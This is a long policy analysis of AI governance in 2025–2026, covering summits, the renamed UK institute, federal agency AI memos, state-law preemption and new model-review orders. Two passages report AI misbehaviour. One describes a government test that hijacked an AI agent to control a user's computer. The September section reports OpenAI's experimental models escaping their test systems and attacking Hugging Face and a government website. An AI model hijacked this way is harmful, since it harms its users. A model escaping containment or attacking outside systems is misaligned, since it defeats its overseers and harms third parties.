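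The companies' promises changed too. In Seoul, many AI companies had committed to publish plans for managing severe risks. In New Delhi, they promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve its performance in neglected languages. These commitments are useful, especially for India, but they do not replace the earlier ones. Some safety work continued in the background. Yoshua Bengio presented a second international report on AI risks, and CAISI still convened a network of government safety institutes.

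### Britain changes a name

On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

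The government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", eWeek reported, although in 2023 it had wanted the institute to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worried about this narrowing. Ian Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, replied in effect that little had changed, because its focus "from the start has been on security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

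Hogarth was mostly right about catastrophic risk. Kyle told Parliament on February 24 that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that publishes debates. The government kept funding research into loss of control through the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Britain therefore kept working on dangers that involve no hostile actor, which some advocates had feared the security label would lead it to neglect. It dropped part of its work on everyday harm and offensive output, the same part that Trump and Vance disliked.

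### The European Union, Canada and Japan

In Paris, Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to add €50 billion to the €150 billion that European companies and investors had pledged. The same week, the European Commission said it intended to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the directive.

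In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the AI Act's rules by up to 16 months. These rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and deal mainly with everyday harm. The Commission did not propose postponing the Act's separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which had taken effect that August. Like Britain, the Commission was retreating further on everyday harm than on catastrophic risk.

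In Canada, a federal bill on "high-impact" AI systems lapsed on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. His successor, Mark Carney, appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that he would put more weight on economic benefits and less on warnings and regulation. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 to promote research and use, with no penalties for companies. Japan changed less than the other countries because its government had already preferred voluntary guidance.

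### Did Washington cause this?

If American pressure had caused these changes, they should have started after Trump returned to office. Several started earlier:

- **France:** The leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024 wrote that they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit". France had therefore dropped "safety" from the title more than five months before Trump's election. President Macron wanted to attract investors, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion.
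- **The European Union:** Von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on European competitiveness in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Draghi published it a year later. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, and criticized the burden of the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act.
- **Britain:** The government adopted a "pro-innovation" approach to digital regulation in July 2021 and wanted to become "a global AI superpower", according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but had not passed any when they wrote. In July 2025 Twycross was still promising legislation.
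- **Japan:** The ruling party was already calling for the world's most "AI-friendly" country in the spring of 2024.

The Commission withdrew the liability proposal in the same week as Vance's speech, which makes the withdrawal look like a response to Washington. But the Commission had prepared its program before he spoke, and the proposal had been stuck for more than two years. The case for American influence on the AI Act is stronger, because by August 2025 Trump was threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Yet dozens of European companies, including Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause in July, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The Commission might well have proposed a delay without Trump's threat.

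American influence is clearest in the wording of international texts. In Paris, American diplomats reportedly kept existential risk out of a statement that they then refused to sign. The timing of Britain's decision to drop "safety" from its AI institute's name also suggests American influence, although Britain acted four months before the United States did. According to CSIS, there were rumors at the Paris summit that the American institute would soon drop the word too, so British officials may have been anticipating that change.

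The United States also influenced Europe by example. Draghi complained mainly that Europe had produced so few technology companies to match the American ones. A European official who read his report could decide to loosen the rules to catch up, without any pressure from Washington. Macron still defended regulation at the summit, saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

### The White House alone, autumn 2026

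By the fall of 2026, Trump's position was less popular abroad. In a September speech at the United Nations, he called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). The same week, the CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, went to the UN to ask for the global cooperation that Trump had just rejected. They warned that people could lose control of AI systems (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

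In the Semafor column *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) judged that the administration and its allies were "lonely" in wanting AI to speed up without government ground rules. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Gold noted that even Xi Jinping took a different view. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China did not oppose international oversight if it came within a UN framework.

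Gold's judgment fits what leaders were saying, but the other governments had not agreed on any ground rules of their own. The declaration they had signed seven months earlier consisted almost entirely of voluntary measures. They also have little leverage. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo in New Delhi that companies develop frontier systems in the United States, "a little bit in China, and basically nowhere else". If 80 countries agreed on a testing rule and those two did not, the rule would apply to almost none of the models that worry safety researchers. The 80 could still keep untested models out of their own markets, but they would then give up technology they had just spent two summits trying to obtain.

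Talks between the United States and China matter more than another summit. Trump and Xi met shortly after Trump's UN speech. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down joint safety work even though the two had made progress on other matters. Even so, by late November the White House had set up the hotline for AI incidents that Amodei praised. A hotline is the least demanding kind of cooperation. It lets one government warn the other about, say, a swarm of AI agents attacking computers in both countries, but it does not require either to test or delay a model.

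Meanwhile, Chinese officials were writing more openly about loss of control. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

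American officials had often dismissed Chinese talk of safety as diplomacy. That is harder to do with essays in *Qiushi*, whose main readers are party members. But China was also seven or eight months behind the United States, and a country that is behind gains from any agreement that slows the leader. Its preference for the UN also serves its interests, because it has a veto in the Security Council. Chinese leaders may be sincerely afraid of losing control of AI and still see an advantage in saying so. American negotiators could learn more by proposing something that would require concessions from both sides, such as letting each other's experts observe safety tests, than by studying the wording of essays.

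## What the 2025 changes did to actual policy

Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute but kept most of the institute's work. To see whether the United States did much the same, it helps to compare what the government requires of companies and of its own agencies, how much money and staff it provides, and what it enforces. If none of these changed, the move from safety to dominance was mainly a change of language.

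A fair comparison sets the 2025 changes against the policies in force when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Biden had announced much more, but some of it was voluntary or unfinished.

| Policy | January 2025 | After Trump's changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government on the most powerful models | Required, though the permanent rule was unfinished | No general federal requirement | Ended |
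| Government testing of companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Kept |
| Risk assessment, testing and appeals when agencies use AI | Required from December 2024 | Required from April 2026 | Kept, after a delay |
| Bias tests, notice and opt-outs when agencies use AI | Required from December 2024 | Not required | Ended |
| Budget for testing frontier models | About $10 million a year | About the same in 2025 | Kept |
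| Enforcement against software with unequal effects on different groups | A federal priority | A low priority | Weakened |
| Federal action against state AI laws | None | Lawsuits and threats to withhold money | Expanded |

### The reporting requirement

Besides sharing test results, companies covered by Biden's reporting requirement had to describe how they protected their models from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. In January 2024 the White House announced that it was collecting this information.

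The Commerce Department never finished the permanent reporting system. In September 2024, after a pilot survey, it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, which it expected to affect no more than 15 companies. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office, as was another that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers who trained large models. The department did not publish what companies had told it, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the reports were.

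When Trump rescinded the order, he ended the instruction to collect reports. The Commerce Department can still survey companies under the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restart the reporting quickly. In the meantime, a company whose tests showed its model could help someone make a pathogen no longer had a general duty to tell the federal government. California has restored part of that duty through SB 53, which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

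Much of the rest of Biden's program for companies was voluntary. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House to test their models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test theirs. Neither arrangement depended on the order. Many of the order's tasks for agencies were one-time reports and guidelines that officials had already completed, so rescinding it could not undo them.

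### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

Biden's strictest AI rules applied to the government itself. The White House budget office (OMB) issued them in a memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. On April 3, 2025, Trump's OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

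| | Biden's memo (M-24-10) | Trump's memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI, which combines the two |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Risk assessment | Covers purpose, benefits, risks and data; agencies should not use AI unless its benefits clearly outweigh its risks | Covers purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights; an official must sign to accept the risk |
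| Testing | Before use, in realistic conditions | Before use, reflecting expected real-world results |
| Independent review | By someone who did not help develop the system | The same |
| Later checks by people | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| Human review of a decision | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Waivers | Allowed if a rule would raise overall risk or block critical operations; agencies must publish them | The same |
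| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for differences in performance between demographic groups and correct harmful ones | Agencies must describe any data on protected groups and any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination |
| Notice that AI led to an adverse decision | Required | Not required |
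| Choosing a human instead of AI | Required where practicable | Required only in pilots, when possible |

Trump's budget office began its memo with "global AI dominance", but it also told agencies to favor AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", a phrase from Trump's 2020 order. The White House said the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction", according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*. Yet the new memo keeps the test for waivers almost word for word. It also keeps the advice that agencies unable to see a model's code should question the model and study its answers.

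Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the similarities between the Trump and Biden memos more striking than the differences. It described the requirement to publish waivers as new, but OMB had already required this under Biden. The new rules do go further in one respect, by letting people seek human review of decisions based on any high-impact AI, including systems that affect only safety.

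The omissions matter most to people the software judges. Suppose a woman applies for a federal loan, and the agency turns her down mainly because an AI system gave her a low score. Under Biden's rules, the agency had to check whether the system made more mistakes about people of her race. It also had to tell her that AI had led to the denial and, where practicable, let her ask for a human decision from the start. Under Trump's rules she can still appeal, but the memo does not require anyone to tell her that AI was involved, so she might never raise the most likely source of the error. Other laws still forbid discrimination and require agencies to give notice of some denials.

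The dropped safeguards had barely taken effect. Biden's deadline for agencies to comply came only four months before Trump's budget office replaced the memo, and agencies could ask for another year. The new memo kept some of the rules but set a deadline 16 months later than Biden's.

Compliance was uneven when the deadline arrived. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on an inquiry to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems, including tools that help doctors interpret colonoscopies and breast exams. The Energy Department had reclassified two Microsoft assistants as not high-impact, which exempted them. That may have been correct for an office assistant, but it shows how an agency can meet the deadline without doing any testing.

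The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had not published updates. Immigration agents at Homeland Security use an app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people from photos of their faces. A missing assessment for that app could matter much more than one for an AI office assistant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the administration had kept "a significant number" of Biden's practices. He saw this as a reason to expect faster compliance, because agencies had been working on those practices since March 2024.

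Neither president's budget office applied these rules to federal grants. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes housing officials who bought security cameras with a federal grant meant to reduce crime, then used facial recognition to monitor their tenants, which the grant did not forbid. Bateyko and Levy found 407 grant opportunities from 2009 to 2024 that funded or encouraged the use of AI, but only nine grant programs with conditions or selection criteria specific to AI.

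### Testing and research on catastrophic risk

The AI Safety Institute was small before Trump took office. Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024, and Biden wanted nearly $50 million for the following year. Britain's institute received about £66 million a year. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Reports that month that NIST was about to dismiss hundreds of recent hires worried the institute's supporters, because the institute was barely a year old and nearly all its staff were recent hires.

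The US AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and kept doing much the same kind of work. Besides evaluating DeepSeek in 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI had agreed to the testing, which was voluntary, as it had been under Biden. CAISI made further testing agreements in 2026.

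The July 2025 action plan gave CAISI more to do and included three substantial proposals on catastrophic risk:

- **Evaluating frontier models:** CAISI would work with developers to test models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models used in American infrastructure.
- **Biosecurity:** Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen both orders and customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on the companies' own assurances.
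- **Interpretability and control:** The Pentagon's research agency would lead a program to understand how AI models reach their answers and to keep them under control. The plan's authors acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and said this made AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

Most of this could have come from the Biden administration. The biosecurity proposal was stricter than Biden's policy, which had relied on DNA suppliers to attest that they were screening orders. But an action plan cannot fund its proposals, and they take effect only if agencies carry them out. In May 2025, Trump had already ordered officials to replace Biden's screening policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

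### The attempt to stop state AI laws

Trump's allies in Congress first tried to block state AI laws through federal legislation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband funding. He then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and the use of people's likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An effort to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill failed that autumn.

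Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. Trump asked his advisers to draft such a law, and in the meantime told agencies to use the powers they had. According to the text in the Federal Register:

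- The attorney general would create a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed. Agencies would also consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state standards.
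- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs".

The proposal for the FCC is surprising because Trump had ended Biden's reporting requirement and was now considering a federal standard of his own. A strict standard could restore the reporting the government lost in January 2025, but a weak one could remove California's reporting duties and put little in their place.

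Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. Axios could not establish whether the task force was responsible for the move.

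Colorado's law would have required disclosures from companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. It exempted systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the Justice Department argued that this exemption allowed companies to treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires. The administration targeted Colorado partly to promote American dominance in AI, but its lawyers still needed a constitutional argument. A court could accept or reject this equal-treatment argument without considering dominance.

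Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Legislators then replaced the law with a version that takes effect in January 2027, though its enforcement is also suspended, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. This is the closest the administration has come to a victory, but it cannot take all the credit, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in August 2025, before Trump's order, after businesses and their own governor objected.

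In August 2026 the department also supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota had banned AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It is hard to see how such tools help the United States stay ahead of China. Trump had promised to leave child safety laws alone, but that promise applies only to the law he wants from Congress, not to the task force.

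On September 4, the judge refused to suspend the Minnesota law. His main reasons, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. xAI has appealed.

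The FTC published its proposed statement on July 1, almost four months late. Under the proposal, the FTC would treat an AI company as deceptive if it secretly steered its model's answers toward an ideological goal, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that the commission used Colorado's law as an example even though the state had already repealed it. EFF (2026) objected that the commission has no authority to preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that it would end up judging which AI answers are accurate. The objection about authority is strong because Congress had considered preempting these laws and declined.

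The threat to broadband money could work without a lawsuit, because a governor might veto a bill to protect a grant. There is little sign that it has stopped states in general. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024, according to Multistate.ai figures cited by S&P Global. After Trump's order, California enacted another AI law, and in October 2026 Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose whether AI was involved in mass layoffs, as Mills reports. Some legislators may still have weakened or dropped bills because of the threat, which a count of enacted laws would not show.

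### Mainly language, or real change?

The best argument that the shift was mainly in language is that Biden had made very little compulsory. Outside the federal government, his main AI safety rule affected at most 15 companies, and the permanent version was never finished. Trump kept the body that tests models and most of the procedure for agencies, and his action plan supported research on controlling AI. Siddiqui and colleagues examined the first months of 2025 and called framing the most notable shift up to then. They found continuity in efforts to shape international technical standards.

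The best case that the 2025 changes affected actual policy starts with civil rights. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", meaning practices that hurt one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. AI discrimination usually takes this form. A hiring tool trained on past hiring decisions can learn a pattern of rejecting black applicants even if the company never told it to. In January, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law had also removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. Rejected applicants can still sue employers over disparate impact, but they are less likely to get the government's help.

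Federal enforcement against AI companies changed too. In December 2025 the FTC canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The agency cited the action plan's instruction to review Biden-era cases that might burden AI innovation.

The best evidence for deciding between the two views is what people could require of a company or agency in January 2025 but no longer can. Federal officials can no longer require reports on powerful models. People judged by an agency's AI lost the right to be told about it and, in many cases, to ask for a human instead. These were real changes, even though the rules were new and agencies might have carried them out badly. Although the two memos have similar wording, the later one dropped the clauses that gave individuals the most protection.

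In 2025, the language on catastrophic risk changed more than the policy did, with the reporting requirement as the main exception. Policy on everyday harm changed substantially, but much of that change came from the administration's campaign against DEI and would probably have happened even if Trump had never adopted the goal of dominance. His order on disparate impact, for example, was not about AI.

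The dominance goal had a clearer effect on state laws, because the litigation task force exists to challenge laws that conflict with it. The federal government had not used its power against state AI laws in this way before. But by October 2026 neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case had produced a ruling against a state law. Trump's lawyers also lack a statute to rely on, and the 99 to 1 vote suggests that getting one would be hard.

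## The China argument and government review of new models

Less than six months after Trump told his lawyers to challenge burdensome state AI laws, his officials were deciding which companies could use Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. The model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it.

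Anthropic shared Mythos with the government and, through Project Glasswing, with a few American technology companies and financial institutions whose software supports much of the internet. When Anthropic wanted to give more companies access, the White House reportedly blocked it on national security grounds (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but officials scrutinized its expanded access less closely. Anthropic was suing the government at the time over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, so it had reason to wonder whether the difference in treatment had a technical basis. A written rule would at least have required officials to apply the same test to both companies.

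Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department had announced agreements that let CAISI test leading developers' models before release. But CAISI's staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the intelligence agencies' hacking expertise, and those agencies also wanted to test models. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos.

*A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026), a paper from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, attributes the administration's new interest in oversight to Mythos and the approaching midterm elections. Mythos explains more of it, because voters had been growing uneasy about AI since 2021, but officials drafted a review program within weeks of learning what Mythos could do. Officials also designed the program around hacking, and it did nothing about jobs, children's mental health or data centers, which worried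 voters more.

### The signing that Trump called off

By the third week of May, officials had a draft executive order that would let developers give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. On May 20 the White House invited company leaders to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

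David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had phoned the president that morning. He had attended briefings on the order earlier in the week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. On the call, however, he warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice and slow down releases, and that a later president could easily make it mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, made similar calls, Kahn reports. Two years earlier, Musk had supported California's SB 1047, which was mandatory and much stricter than the order.

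Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to endanger that lead. An anonymous source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Trump may have had both motives.

If American models were about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, 90 days would be more than a third of the lead. But the review would have delayed a model's release without stopping its developer from working on the next one, and it would have given American security agencies the model before anyone else. The review would therefore have done little harm to American dominance if that means having better technology than China. It could have done more harm if dominance means market share, because a customer who has to wait three months for one model may buy another, although that one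 might well be American too.

Trump's reasoning also does not depend on the size of the American lead over China. In January 2025, DeepSeek's success suggested that the lead was small, and Sacks treated it as proof that Trump was right to drop Biden's rules. In May 2026, Trump treated a comfortable lead as a reason to avoid new rules. A useful version of the argument would need an estimate of how much a particular review would reduce the lead, and a comparison of that loss with the harm the review might prevent.

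Frazier and Rozenshtein come closer to this. They accept that losing 90 days matters in a fast race and that someone could sincerely think the security gain too small to justify the delay. They also worry that officials who help choose which companies get early access could favor some over others. They still think the review was worthwhile, partly because without it the government would keep getting access through back channels, on terms it set case by case. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless".

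### The order that Trump signed

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, twelve days after calling off the ceremony. Under the text in the Federal Register, the review has five steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They had 60 days to do this.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
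3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as banks and utilities can strengthen their defenses before the public gets the model.

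Most of the order concerns the government's own defenses. Agencies had 30 days to start protecting their networks against AI-assisted attacks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

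The best-known change from the draft was the cut from 90 days to 30, but it may be smaller than it looks. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, an earlier outline asked for access 90 days before a model's public release. The 30 days in the signed order end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and the order does not say how long the partners should have it before the public does. A developer that gave the government 30 days and its partners another 60 would release its model on the same day as under the draft, but the developer now decides whether to include that second wait.

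Sacks had objected even though the draft already stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a mandatory license. Shortening the review did not make it less likely to turn into a license, and a later president could still issue a stricter order. The change addressed only one of Sacks's three objections, delay, which bears most directly on competition with China. Either Trump cared most about that objection, or it was the easiest to meet.

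The clause also gives developers only limited protection, because it limits how officials may read one section of the order and does not affect any powers they have under other laws. The same month, officials used other means to restrict access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if a company declined the voluntary review, the government could still control who used its model.

The government may also lack the staff to do the reviews well. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under a 90-day review at any time, compared with two under a 30-day review. A shorter review would give each model more testers but less time, so the total work per model would stay the same. The German Marshall Fund puts CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30. If 25 people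 tested two new models a month, each model would get about a year of one person's work.

Other agencies can help, but the main civilian cybersecurity agency had shrunk from 3,400 employees to 2,200 under Trump. The order directed officials to hire more specialists through the Tech Force, a recruitment program that had brought in ten people by late May, according to Defense One.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had run voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It does not list Meta or xAI, whose leaders had lobbied against the May draft. A voluntary system can work well while the companies with the most dangerous models cooperate, but officials have few other options if one of them stops.

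### The national security memorandum

In the same week as the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says that agencies must adopt AI faster, buy it from several companies, and make sure that no company can, without approval, disable, degrade or change a system the military relies on. The last two instructions respond to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose limits on military use had made officials worry about depending on one supplier.

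The memorandum also requires the AI systems that agencies use to be "robust, steerable, controllable". This is a safety requirement in the ordinary sense, since commanders and safety researchers both need models that follow orders. The fact sheet presents the requirement as protection for soldiers and lists the administration's other AI policies under the heading "Driving American AI dominance".

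Trump's memorandum replaced one that Biden signed in October 2024, which, according to the fact sheet, burdened the agencies with "ideological mandates". In that earlier memorandum, Biden had told the Commerce Department to lead tests of whether models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The fact sheet does not mention such tests, though Trump had given CAISI much the same task in his 2025 action plan. Trump revoked Biden's presidential instruction in the same week that he created a formal review of models' hacking ability, which covers fewer kinds of catastrophic risk.

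### Trump's supporters disagree

A few days before the canceled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter asking Trump to require tests of powerful models and to approve the models before release. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. The signers objected to letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public without safeguards. The China argument does not address this complaint, because the signers distrusted American executives, and an American lead would give those executives more power.

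Trump's advisers disagreed too. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested in May that the government might license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Yet Curi reports that Wiles and Bessent worked privately for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition among developers.

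None of these advisers publicly questioned the goal of staying ahead of China, but they disagreed about whether oversight would help or hurt that effort. Supporters could argue, as Frazier and Rozenshtein do, that large companies will hesitate to use the latest models if they cannot tell how risky they are, and that a major attack carried out with an American model would lead to hasty and much harsher rules. This revives part of Biden's argument that testing helps American AI to spread, though the main concern is now hackers rather than foreign customers' doubts.

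Republican voters were closer to Bannon than to Sacks. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published the day after the canceled signing, 79 percent of Republican voters favored government safety testing of AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted the government to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat.

The stronger power was more popular. Mentioning national security may have helped, as advocates who restated AI risk in those terms had hoped. But the second question also assumed that the model was a threat, and few people want a company to release something they have just been told is dangerous. The institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and its questions, as Kahn describes them, did not mention delay or China. Gallup found similar support when it asked people to accept slower development in return for rules. However, America's New Majority Project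 found that the prospect of China taking the lead could weaken Republicans' support for limits. Trump's supporters generally wanted testing, and the argument about China was the most likely to change their minds.

### "Hoax" and the September accord

In September, a second scare tested the administration's approach. It began when OpenAI's experimental models escaped the closed systems where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government website, and other developers reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The models had acted against their developers' wishes, not at the direction of a hostile government or criminal, and Trump's June order had largely left out this danger.

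Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on September 12, and other chief executives soon backed the idea. The next day Trump acknowledged that AI needed some regulation, without saying what kind, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day later he withdrew that acknowledgement in six social media posts. He called the fear that AI would take over the world a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also said the country could not afford to lose the race with China.

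The Hugging Face attack happened, and OpenAI itself had disclosed it, though Trump had a point that it did little damage and does not prove that AI will ever take over. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had been suggesting that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election. Trump also asked why AI companies would want rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The idea that regulation would bankrupt leading companies is hard to reconcile with Sacks's older complaint that they want it because it protects them from competitors.

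Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House with the companies whose warnings he had dismissed. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the main steps are for each company to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a board committee review the results.

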